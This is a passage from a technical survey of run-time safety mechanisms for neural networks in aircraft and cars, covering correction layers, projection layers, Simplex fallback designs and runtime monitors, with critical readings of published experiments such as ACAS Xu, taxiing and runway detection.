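Transparency also protects accuracy, provided that the constraints never forbid the correct class. If the network's top class is correct, some permitted ranking puts it first, and the layer keeps it. The layer therefore replaces only wrong top classes, so the correction can raise the network's accuracy but cannot lower it. However, if a rule relies on an outdated map and forbids the correct class, the layer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because it always gives the constraint priority over the network's output.

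The proofs make no assumption about the network's weights. A developer can therefore retrain the network and keep the guarantee, but would have to restart any record of failure-free trials. The proofs cover only the algorithm, so the assurance case still needs evidence that the code implements it correctly and that the measurements used in the conditions are accurate.

### How long the correction takes

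Let $m$ be the number of classes, $\alpha$ the number of constraints, and $p_i$ the number of alternatives in constraint $i$. The worst-case cost of the layer is

$$O\!\left(\log(m)\prod_{i=1}^{\alpha} p_i + m\log(m)\right)$$

The first term is for the search through the alternatives and the second is for the sort. The formula does not include the size of the network. The product can grow quickly, since ten constraints with four alternatives each, all active at once, give a list of over a million combinations. The general problem of satisfying such ordering constraints is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. The formula also counts a matrix operation as a single step, which understates the running time on any processor that has to process the entries one by one.

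Leino and colleagues expect the worst case to be rare, since the layer stops at the first workable alternative without generating the rest. They tested this with random constraints on an artificial task, varying the number of constraints, alternatives and classes and the depth of the network. Only the number of classes had much effect on how long the layer took. But the random alternatives were easy to satisfy, with about three comparisons each, and the conditions of any two constraints had only about a 30% chance of overlapping. A developer with denser rules could list the combinations of conditions that can hold together and time the slowest one before the system enters service.

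On the benchmark tasks, the layer added an average of 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds per input. The increase was smallest for ACAS Xu, but its networks are so fast that the layer made each prediction up to eight times slower. ACAS Xu has one second to produce each advisory, and correcting the outputs for a hundred possible states one after another would take only 26 milliseconds. The experiments measured these averages on a desktop graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. An aircraft needs a time limit that holds for every input on its own hardware, which the experiments did not measure.

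### What the experiments tested

The benchmark tasks use the three kinds of constraint from the previous section:

| Task | Constraints | Before correction | After correction | Time added per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9 published properties | 9 of 45 networks safe | 45 of 45 safe | 0.26 ms |
| Collision detection | 500 robustness rules | 328 guaranteed | 500 guaranteed | about 0.5 ms |
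| CIFAR-100 | 20 consistency rules | Violated on about 98% of inputs | No violations | 0.77 and 0.82 ms |

The two CIFAR-100 times are for networks with about 1 million and about 24 million parameters. Correction took only 5% longer for the larger network, which supports the claim that correction time does not depend on network size.

The safety results for ACAS Xu and collision detection follow from the proof, since the constraints can be met at every input. The experiments could add evidence about accuracy, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. The training data for the ACAS Xu networks are not public, so Leino and colleagues tested each network on 5,000 random points labelled by the original networks. The original networks score 100% on this test by construction. The corrected networks also scored 100%, which means that they gave the same top class as the originals at every test point,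 whether or not that class was right.

The layer never had to change the top class at any test point. This is unsurprising because nearly all the unsafe networks violate the rule against ranking "clear of conflict" last, and the layer can always enforce that rule without changing the top class. The rule also applies to only about 1/5,000 of the input space, so a test set of 5,000 random points contains about one such input on average.

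In the collision-detection task, none of the test points violated a constraint, so the layer had nothing to correct. In the CIFAR-100 task, it corrected almost every output but could not change the top class, because each rule takes the top class as given and only rearranges the classes below it. The three benchmarks therefore do not measure how often a replacement top class is right. A developer could measure this for ACAS Xu by finding the grid points where the layer changes the advisory and comparing each replacement with the lookup table.

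### Proof, constrained training and repair

A developer can also try to make the network itself obey the constraints, before it enters service.

| Method | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof after training | The constraint holds on every input it covers, if the proof succeeds | The proof may fail or take too long |
| Constrained training | The constraint holds if the training reaches its target | It may never reach it, and accuracy may fall |
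| Repair of the weights | Some methods prove that the repaired network meets the constraint | The repair may change correct outputs elsewhere |
| Correction layer | The constraint holds wherever it can be met | The replacement may be wrong, and the layer must run with every prediction |

The advantage of a successful proof is that the system needs no extra component in flight. But the original proofs for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 neurons each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If a proof fails, the solver may return an input on which the network breaks the rule, but it does not repair the network. Leino and colleagues write that retraining after each failure takes a great deal of computation for large networks, and that the cycle of training and checking may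 never end. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers rules from the activity of a network's neurons, can split a proof into smaller parts and reuse some of them for other properties.

Leino and colleagues compare their layer with ART, a 2020 method for constrained training. ART adds a term to the training objective that measures how far the network is from provably meeting the constraints. If the term reaches zero, the network is safe, but training may end before it does. ART made all 45 ACAS Xu networks safe, and in the collision-detection task it could guarantee 481 of the 500 rules.

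The retrained ACAS Xu networks scored about 94% on a test that used the original networks' outputs as labels. This test counts any departure from the original advisory as an error, even if the new advice is better, so it favours the correction layer, which changed no advisories at the test points. The collision detection result is better evidence that retraining reduces accuracy. The original network scored 99.9% on that task, so the labels were not just its own outputs, and ART lowered the score to 96.8%.

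Repair methods change the weights of a trained network. NNrepair derives a standard of correct behaviour from rules that *Prophecy* infers, expresses the necessary changes as constraints, and solves them with a general-purpose solver. A method by Sotoudeh and Thakur can prove that the repaired network meets the constraints, at least for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, but it relies on heuristics to preserve accuracy. Leino and colleagues warn that such repairs can reduce accuracy on inputs that the constraints do not cover. A correction layer cannot reduce accuracy in this way, because it leaves outputs unchanged if they already satisfy the constraints.

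The methods also work in combination. Training that makes a network mostly safe leaves fewer violations for the layer to correct. Leino and colleagues built their layer so that a network can train with it attached, but a simple attempt at this showed no clear advantage over adding the layer after training.

### Numerical outputs: exact and approximate correction

Many learnt components produce numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle, and a projection layer corrects an unsafe number by moving it to the nearest permitted value. If a network outputs 12 metres per second and the limit is 10, the layer changes the output to 10. This method is less useful for a ranking. If "stop" scores 3.8 and "give way" 4.1, but a rule requires "stop" to rank higher, the nearest scores on the boundary are 3.95 for both, which is a tie. Leino and colleagues avoid the tie by swapping the scores, so that "stop"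 gets 4.1 and "give way" 3.8.

With several limits at once, the nearest permitted point is harder to find. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, treat limits of the form $A(x)\,y \le b(x)$, which are linear in the output $y$ but may change with the input $x$. In an invented example, a network sets the power of two motors. Each may draw at most 1 kilowatt, and together they may draw at most 1.5. The network proposes 1.6 and 0.7, which breaks the first motor's limit and the joint one. The layer works as follows:

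1. It picks every single limit and every pair of limits. With $n$ outputs, it would go up to groups of $n$.
2. For each group, it moves the proposal to the closest point at which those limits hold exactly. Here the six candidates are (1, 0.7), (1.6, 1), (1.2, 0.3), (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).
3. It discards the candidates that break any other limit, which leaves (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).
4. It returns the candidate nearest to the proposal, (1, 0.5).

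Where a group of limits leaves some freedom, a second learnt component can also move the candidate along the boundary, towards a point that serves the task better. Zhao and colleagues prove that the output satisfies every limit whenever such an output exists. Like the correction layer for rankings, the method satisfies the limits exactly but has a similar drawback, since $m$ limits can produce up to $2^m - 1$ groups. In an optimisation task with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, the layer took about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs. An ordinary network took about a thousandth of that time but broke every equation, while a conventional solver satisfied them all but took 26 seconds.

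Limits with curved boundaries, such as the edge of a round obstacle, rarely allow a direct calculation. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, approach them in small steps. At each step, the layer replaces the curved limits by straight ones that match them near the current output, and moves towards satisfying those:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J_k^{\top}\left(J_k J_k^{\top} + \varepsilon I\right)^{-1} r(y_k)$$

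Here $r(y_k)$ lists the violations at step $k$, $J_k$ contains the slopes of the limits, and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number that shortens the steps. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, so it eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. They assume that the limits change smoothly and that the output never gets stuck at a point where no small step reduces the violation. A developer would have to show that these assumptions hold for the system's constraints.

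The result after a finite number of steps is approximate. Goertzen and colleagues planned paths for a small wheeled robot around an obstacle, with 80 constraints and 500 steps per plan. Over 100 starting positions, the worst violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.0057, for a quantity that had to be at least 1. The worst violation of the equations of motion was 0.058, so a planned position could differ slightly from the one the robot would actually reach. Both errors are much smaller than the 0.045 and 0.209 from a network that was only penalized for violations during training. A developer could enlarge the obstacle in the constraint to allow for the method's errors, but other inputs could produce larger errors than the worst in these 100 trials.

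*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes an iterative layer that starts from a permitted point and moves towards the best correction without leaving the permitted region, which must be an ellipsoid. If the calculation stops early, the output is safe but further than necessary from the network's proposal, whereas the output of HardNet++ may still break a constraint.

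A layer that satisfies the constraints exactly can still change outputs that were already permitted. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes a layer that pulls every output towards a fixed point inside the permitted region, which makes the network easier to train. Suppose the permitted speeds run from 0 to 10, the fixed point is 5 and the pull shortens the distance to it by a tenth. A permitted output of 8 then becomes 7.7. A developer who has tested the network without the layer cannot assume the results hold once it is added, because the layer changes almost every output.

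For this reason, most of these layers take part in the training, so that the network learns to make proposals that the layer can correct well. Zhao and colleagues compared training with and without the layer on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among three obstacles. With the layer in place during training, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision. When they added the projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal, even though each of its commands obeyed the limits.

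The hardest test among these methods had 200 curved constraints. *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) planned paths for a car through fields of eight obstacles and corrected each path in at most 50 steps. The method converges only if the network's proposal is already close enough to a permitted path. It found a collision-free path in 93.8% of 20,000 test scenarios, compared with 36% for a network that did not handle constraints. The scenario generator ensured that each scenario had at least one possible path, so the method failed in about 1,240 solvable cases. Some of these failures may have occurred because the constraints model the car as three circles, while the final test used its exact rectangular shape.

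Checking a finished path takes much less work than finding one. A developer can therefore add an exact test after an approximate layer and reject any output that fails it. This combination never outputs a path that breaks the tested rule, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment it would have left the car without a path in about one in sixteen scenarios.

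## Switching to a trusted fallback

When a run-time layer rejects an output, another component has to act in its place, because a car without a planned path is still moving. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to Lui Sha, one of their number, who developed it for control systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. It has three parts:

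- The high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. In a system that relies on a classifier, the classifier belongs to this part.
- The fallback, or high-assurance controller, is simpler. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), its task is to stabilise the system and guarantee safety, if necessary at the cost of performance.
- The decision module watches the state of the system and the actions that the high-performance controller proposes, and decides which controller is in charge.

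The fallback can do much less than the component it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. A car's fallback might only be able to brake in its lane, but a developer can prove much more about it than about a neural network that drives the car. *RTA CPS*, a study of run-time assurance for systems that combine software with physical machinery, describes the aim as moving the burden of analysis and testing to the run-time mechanism, where proof is easier.

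Switching to a trusted fallback protects the system only if the switch happens while recovery is still possible, the fallback can keep the system safe from any state in which it may take over, and no fault affects both the fallback and the component it replaces.

### Switching in time

The recoverable region, $R$, is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe if it takes over and stays in control. A system can be outside this region before anything has gone wrong. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, five metres from a wall, has not yet hit it. The decision module therefore has to look ahead. If it decides every $T$ seconds, it can leave the learnt controller in charge at state $x$ only if

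$$\text{Reach}_T(x) \subseteq R$$

where $\text{Reach}_T(x)$ contains every state that the system could enter in the next $T$ seconds under the learnt controller.

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The braking distance is $20^2/(2 \times 6)$, or 33.3 metres. The module decides ten times a second, and the learnt controller can accelerate by up to 3 metres per second squared. Before the next decision, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it would need 34.3 metres to stop. The fallback therefore has to take over when the gap falls below about 36.4 metres. On a wet road, where the fallback can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 70.7 metres. If the module used the dry-road limit there, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13.5 metres per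 second.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching logic is limited by how well the recoverable region is described. The fallback takes over needlessly if the developer draws the region too small, and too late to help if the region is too large. Some methods derive a formula for the switch in advance, which saves computing time in operation, but the examples in that paper predict only one control period ahead. Others compute the reachable states while the system runs and must finish within the time available for each decision.

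Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, used machine learning for the switch itself, and the learnt switch consistently outperformed a human-engineered one in the experiments. But the safety argument depends on the switch, so a developer who adopts a learnt one has to assure a second learnt component, which is the problem Simplex was meant to avoid.

The module can also return control to the learnt controller once the danger has passed. If it did so at the same 36.4 metres, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. A developer can prevent this by requiring a larger gap, say 50 metres, before the module switches back.

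### A fallback that stays safe

Bansal and colleagues assume that the system starts in a set of states and that, from every state in the set, the fallback has an action that satisfies the safety constraints and keeps the system in the set. The fallback can then keep the system safe for as long as it is in control.

Their theorem shows that the system never selects an action that violates the safety constraints. This protects the system over time only if the constraints are strict enough. Suppose the car in the example is 34 metres from the obstacle and the learnt controller proposes to accelerate. A constraint that only forbids contact with the obstacle during the next tenth of a second would allow this, and the fallback would then have too little room to brake. The constraint must also require the next state to be recoverable.

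Sometimes no fallback can help. In Bak and Tran's study, the slow ownship turned at once but still too late, and a fallback limited to the same turns might have done no better.

The remaining condition is that the fallback should not share the classifier's faults. A second copy of the same network would make the same mistakes, so the fallback should use a different method or sensor. Even then, the classifier and the fallback may share a power supply, a computer or a wrong assumption about the road. The more often they fail together, the less credit the fallback deserves in the safety argument.

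### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

ACAS Xu's lookup table is an unusually good fallback. In the hybrid design of *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, a check module finds the box of input space that contains the current encounter. If that box is on a stored list of failures, the advisory comes from the "safety net", which is an extract of the lookup table. Otherwise, it comes from the neural network.

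Damour and colleagues draw up the list before the system enters service, by checking in four steps whether the network's advisories in each box stay within the table's:

1. They fix the speeds and place the aircraft at the same altitude, so that only the distance and two angles vary. This gives 304,000 boxes.
2. They run DeepPoly, a fast solver that computes a set containing every output the network can produce in the box, and possibly some that it cannot. If even this enlarged set stays within the table's advisories, the box passes.
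3. They give the remaining boxes to Reluplex and Planet, two exact solvers that are much slower.
4. They put each box that still fails on the list, and keep the matching extract of the table.

For the published networks, DeepPoly took 14 minutes and the exact solvers another 63 hours. Damour and colleagues also trained two networks of their own, using the whole table for both training and testing. This is acceptable because these networks, unlike a road-sign classifier, only need to match the table. DeepPoly took 15 and 16 minutes for these networks, and the exact solvers took 48 and 56 hours. DeepPoly worked well where the scores of the advisories are far apart but poorly where they are close together, which is mostly where the system orders a turn. The exact solvers therefore had to handle the encounters that matter most.

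The design stores each failed box as two opposite corners, each with three four-byte coordinates, so a box takes 24 bytes. The list for the published networks takes 974 kB, which implies about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13% of the total. The lists for the two new networks take 4.1 and 4.0 kB, or about 170 boxes each. These figures seem to leave out the table extracts, since the corners alone use all 24 bytes. Even with them, the total should be far below the size of the full table.

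The main restriction is that the speeds are fixed. The ownship flies at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. Damour and colleagues consider these speeds the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft need similar decisions, but the networks have to handle speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second. Slower aircraft are also not always safer, since Bak and Tran's safety proof held only for fast ownships. Their result applies to the networks rather than the table, but it is a reason to test the whole range of speeds.

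Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports a follow-up in which both speeds vary. This raises the number of boxes from 304,000 to nearly 37 million:

| Network | Fixed speeds | Varying speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Published network | 84% of boxes proved in 5 days | More than a year |
| Adversarial training | 94% in 17 hours | 93.4% in 29 days |
| Trained with deel-lip | 92% in 26 minutes | 92.9% in 3 days |

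Adversarial training uses inputs chosen to provoke errors. Deel-lip is a software library for building networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, which makes them easier to analyse. So the choice of network greatly affects how much work the proof takes, even when the share of proved boxes is similar.

The follow-up also weakens the argument about memory. With 93.4% of the boxes proved, about 2.4 million remain unproved. Each box takes 40 bytes, with five coordinates per corner, so storing every box separately would take about 97 MB, most of the 120 MB that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen allowed for the whole system. A designer could merge neighbouring boxes to save space. The result also makes the 170 failed boxes in the earlier work look surprisingly few, since even proving 94% at fixed speeds leaves about 18,000 unproved.

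In this design, the switch causes no delay, because the table can supply an advisory in the same second. The fallback is also as safe as the table, though the hybrid does not behave exactly like the table. In boundary boxes, the network may choose a different advisory, and over a whole encounter these differences can change the aircraft's path. The design is weakest at separating faults, because the network, the check module and the table all use the same measurements. If the system misjudges the distance to the intruder, it looks up the wrong box and may get the wrong advisory from either the network or the table.

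### A taxiing aircraft that slows down or stops

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a run-time layer that Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built for a neural network that guides an aircraft on the ground. The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. A learnt component that works from camera images has no lookup table to fall back on. The run-time layer has to keep the aircraft on the paved surface while avoiding unnecessary stops, since a stationary aircraft on a runway is also a hazard.

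Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline without using the network:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements | By default |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | Add up acceleration measurements, starting from the last good estimate | If neither of the others is available |

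A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager then chooses between normal speed, slow and halt. It uses the aircraft's current position and the position where it would stop if it braked now, so it can act before the aircraft reaches the edge. Slowing down is often enough, because at half the speed the aircraft needs only a quarter of the distance to stop, and the network and monitors have more time to improve their estimates. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when to resume after the aircraft has slowed or stopped.

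To test the run-time layer, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and used it to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and used it at noon. With the layer in place, the monitors detected the predicted deviation and slowed or halted the aircraft in time. The runs used an experimental taxiing platform built by Boeing, and Collins Aerospace presents videos of runs with and without the layer.

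This is good evidence that the layer can catch a large and persistent defect, but much weaker evidence about rare errors. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rates of missed deviations and unnecessary stops, and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents the work as a demonstration of how these technologies could ensure safe operation. The tests also varied the lighting, which affects the network but not GPS. Fog or a dirty lens could mislead both the network and the vision monitor, and GPS may be unavailable at the same time.

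Part of the argument rests on proof rather than tests. Each component in the design has a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A simplified contract for the contingency manager might assume that the selected estimate is accurate to within a metre, and guarantee that the aircraft stops before it leaves the paved surface. A tool called AGREE checks that one component's guarantees cover another's assumptions. The team also generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that each meets its specification. These proofs don't show that the GPS estimate is accurate to within a metre, which requires evidence about the receiver and the airport.

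Cofer also questions whether developers can always find monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learnt component. Taxiing is a favourable case because several simple instruments can measure the same distance and the aircraft can usually stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the team's design for its next problem, airborne collision avoidance, includes a conventional avoidance function as the fallback. Cofer (2023) describes a formal check of Boeing's collision-avoidance network that found a case in which the ownship did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* also describes a flight demonstration of a neural collision-avoidance system with a run-time layer around it.

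### Whether the checker may use learnt outputs

Designers normally keep the output of learnt components out of the decision module and the fallback, because an error that the module should catch could otherwise affect the module's own decision. Bansal and colleagues write that safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft prohibit using unverifiable information in this way.

The ban has a cost, which they illustrate with an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Its fallback detects obstacles by lidar, with a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

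$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.2 metres, an obstacle half a metre tall would be certain to appear within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from just under 19 metres per second, ignoring any reaction time, so the guarantee holds up to that speed. But the algorithm does not know where the lanes are. It may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

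Synergistic Simplex lets the fallback use the learnt lane detector. If the lidar finds an obstacle in the car's own lane, the fallback brakes. In a neighbouring lane, it only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles further away. Bansal and colleagues ask when such borrowing is safe, and answer by drawing the system as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread. Everything depends on where the borrowed function stands in relation to the learnt obstacle detector, which is the component that the fallback protects against:

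- If no path of arrows connects the two in either direction, the fallback may use the function. The lane detector is their example.
- If the function feeds the obstacle detector, as a stage that prepares the images would, the fallback may not use it, since one fault could disable both the detector and the fallback.
- If the function depends on the obstacle detector's output, a link to the fallback would lie outside their model, and they exclude it.

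They prove that, with the lane detector, the car remains protected if the obstacle detector is the only component at fault. Perception Simplex offers the same guarantee, so they conclude that the new design preserves it.

The guarantee does not cover a fault in both detectors, and here the new design is worse. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a faulty lane detector causes a dangerous plan, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that a faulty lane detector misleads the fallback. If both detectors are faulty, the probability of a dangerous plan is:

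| Design | Formula | With $f_1 = 0.5$, $f_2 = 0.8$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 0.7 |

The values in the last column are invented. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs brakes. The comparison is not quite fair, because a car with a poor estimate of its lane may drift without hitting anything, whereas a fallback that assigns a parked lorry to the wrong lane may fail to brake for it.

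How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which the condition on the graph does not limit. The condition rules out a path from one detector to the other, but not a common cause. Both detectors use the same sensors, and in the experiments a single end-to-end network produced both outputs. If they share an early stage of that network, a fault there could affect the obstacle detector directly and the fallback through the lane detector. The theorem assumes that the lane detector works, so it would still be true but would not cover this case. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem needs separate evidence that joint failures are rare.

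Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario. They simulated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the network alone collided in every run, while both fallback designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped the car every time. When it stood in the next lane, no system collided, but the car completed the route in all ten runs with the network alone, in one with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex.

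The lane information reduced unnecessary stops, but the tests provide little evidence about the added risk because they assumed that lane detection was always correct. They also used only stationary obstacles, in daylight and clear weather. The guarantee extends to obstacles that move away from the car but not to a pedestrian who crosses its path.

The fallback can also send information to the learnt controller, which is much less risky than the reverse. It reports the obstacle and requests a new plan instead of braking at once. It then checks the new plan and takes over only if that plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way, because it sometimes changed lanes before it had to brake. A mistake in the new plan does not matter as long as the check is sound and leaves enough time to brake.

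### Choosing between a fallback and correction

A fallback requires the developer to know a safe alternative behaviour, while a correction layer requires only a rule that the output must obey. For a taxiing aircraft, stopping is usually safe, and the developer does not need a rule that covers every possible wrong estimate. For an aircraft in flight, the developer has to supply a fallback that can fly the avoidance manoeuvre. If no such fallback exists, correction may be the only option, since the developer can easily write a rule such as "do not rank 'clear of conflict' first" without knowing which turn is best.

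A fallback usually supports a stronger claim than a correction does. After a correction, the turn still comes from the network, whereas in the hybrid ACAS Xu design it comes from the table. However, a correction layer can leave most of the network's output in place, while a fallback that stops the car ends the journey to avoid one error.

A system can use both a correction layer and a fallback, switching to the fallback when the layer abstains because the constraints conflict. If the fallback chooses from the same classes, any ranking it produces will also violate a constraint. For example, if the fallback for ACAS Xu is the lookup table, an abstention means that the table violates a constraint at that input, and the developer should find out whether the constraint is wrong. Otherwise, the fallback has to do something outside the list of classes, such as braking, or the developer has to decide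 in advance which constraint the system may violate.

An abstention may also come too late. Suppose one rule requires "stop" to outrank "give way" because the map shows a stop sign, and another requires the reverse because most of the recent images showed a give-way sign. The layer abstains, and the fallback brakes as if for a stop sign. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs nearly 19 metres to stop. If the conflict first appears 12 metres from the junction, the car will enter the junction before it stops. The developer can look for such conflicts before the system enters service, then check that the fallback can recover from every state in which they occur.

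When a planner's corrected path may fail a final check, as happened in about one in sixteen of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, the developer can prepare the fallback in advance. The system accepts a new path only if the path ends with the car stopped in a safe place, and it stores the last accepted path. If the next path fails the check, the car follows the stored one to its end. This works as long as obstacles stay where the system expected them, so in moving traffic the system would have to predict where other vehicles could go while the car stops.

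## Rejecting inputs the classifier may get wrong

A correction layer can rarely protect a classifier that reads camera images, because a program cannot check most of the useful conditions from the image alone. The developer can instead add a monitor that rejects the input or the output when it detects signs of a likely error. The monitor does not supply the right answer, so the system also needs a safe way to continue without an answer from the classifier.

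### What a monitor can read

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, the input, or the network itself. Its example is a network that draws a box around the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

A design-domain monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain by comparing measurements from other sensors, such as GPS, with limits from the specification. The aircraft in the example must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) and roll no more than 10 degrees either way, with similar ranges for its other angles. Engineers can verify simple rules like these, but the rules miss every error that occurs inside the limits and cannot detect conditions that no sensor measures.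 For example, the runway system's design domain excludes fog, but its data set contains no weather information. The monitor therefore checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, and accepts images taken in fog.

An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data, since networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike those they learnt from. The monitor in the runway system computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and set limits at the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. These properties don't capture what an image shows, so a normally lit image of a motorway that resembles a runway would probably pass. More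 complex methods can compare the content too, but they still miss errors on images that resemble the training data, because they don't examine what the network does with an image.

An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or its output for signs of error. It may reject an answer because the network's confidence is low, several networks disagree, or the bounding box jumps or disappears between successive images. The monitor in the runway system reads the values in the last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues collected these values for correct detections in the training images and enclosed them in boxes, each of which sets a range for every value. Suppose the layer had only two values, and correct detections gave 2.0 to 3.1 for the first and 0.4 to 0.9 for the second. The monitor would reject a detection with values of 2.5 and 1.7 because 1.7 is outside the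 second range. The monitor misses a wrong detection whose values fall inside a box.

Many published detectors of unusual inputs also read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these detectors as out-of-model-scope monitors, because a strange internal value can come from an unusual input or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which identifies the internal features that the network's final stage relies on and discards the prediction if they are absent. This check is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident answer without the features that should support it.

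### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by three numbers, each a share of all cases. The safety gain is the share in which the classifier's output is wrong and the monitor rejects it. The residual hazard is the share in which the output is wrong and the monitor accepts it. The availability cost is the share in which the output is right and the monitor rejects it.

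In an invented example, a classifier processes 1,000 images, of which 100 are unlike its training data. It gets 20 of the unusual images wrong and 45 of the other 900. An out-of-distribution monitor identifies the unusual images perfectly and rejects all of them:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | 20 | 80 |
| Monitor accepts | 45 | 855 |

The safety gain is 0.020, the residual hazard 0.045 and the availability cost 0.080. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the classifier's own error rate, which is 0.065 here. Although the monitor made no mistakes at its own task, it let through more than two-thirds of the classifier's errors and rejected four correct outputs for every error it stopped.

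*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues against judging monitors by how well they recognise unusual inputs, because a classifier can handle some unusual inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones. Its experiments on popular data sets showed that very good detection results could give a false impression of safety, and it proposes judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and notes that even the training data often contain examples that the classifier gets wrong.

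### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained their network on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the original 12,212 training images met the limits on position and attitude, so they discarded the rest. They then tested the network on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two covered together.

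| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Design domain and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

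With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. The monitors largely caught different errors, since their combined safety gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. However, the monitors also rejected many correct detections, amounting to 0.311 of all images.

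The last column, calculated from the other figures, is less encouraging. The three monitors together rejected about 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 0.120, so most of the improvement came from using fewer images. The network was only slightly more reliable on the remaining images than on the full set. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, since the network had misclassified 38% of the images it rejected, compared with 22% for the design-domain monitor and 21% for the out-of-distribution monitor. Those last two rates are barely above the network's overall error rate of 20%.

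The out-of-distribution monitor did much better in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness at three levels of severity. They left out the design-domain monitor, since the corruptions did not change the recorded position and attitude. Four of the 15 cases show the range of results:

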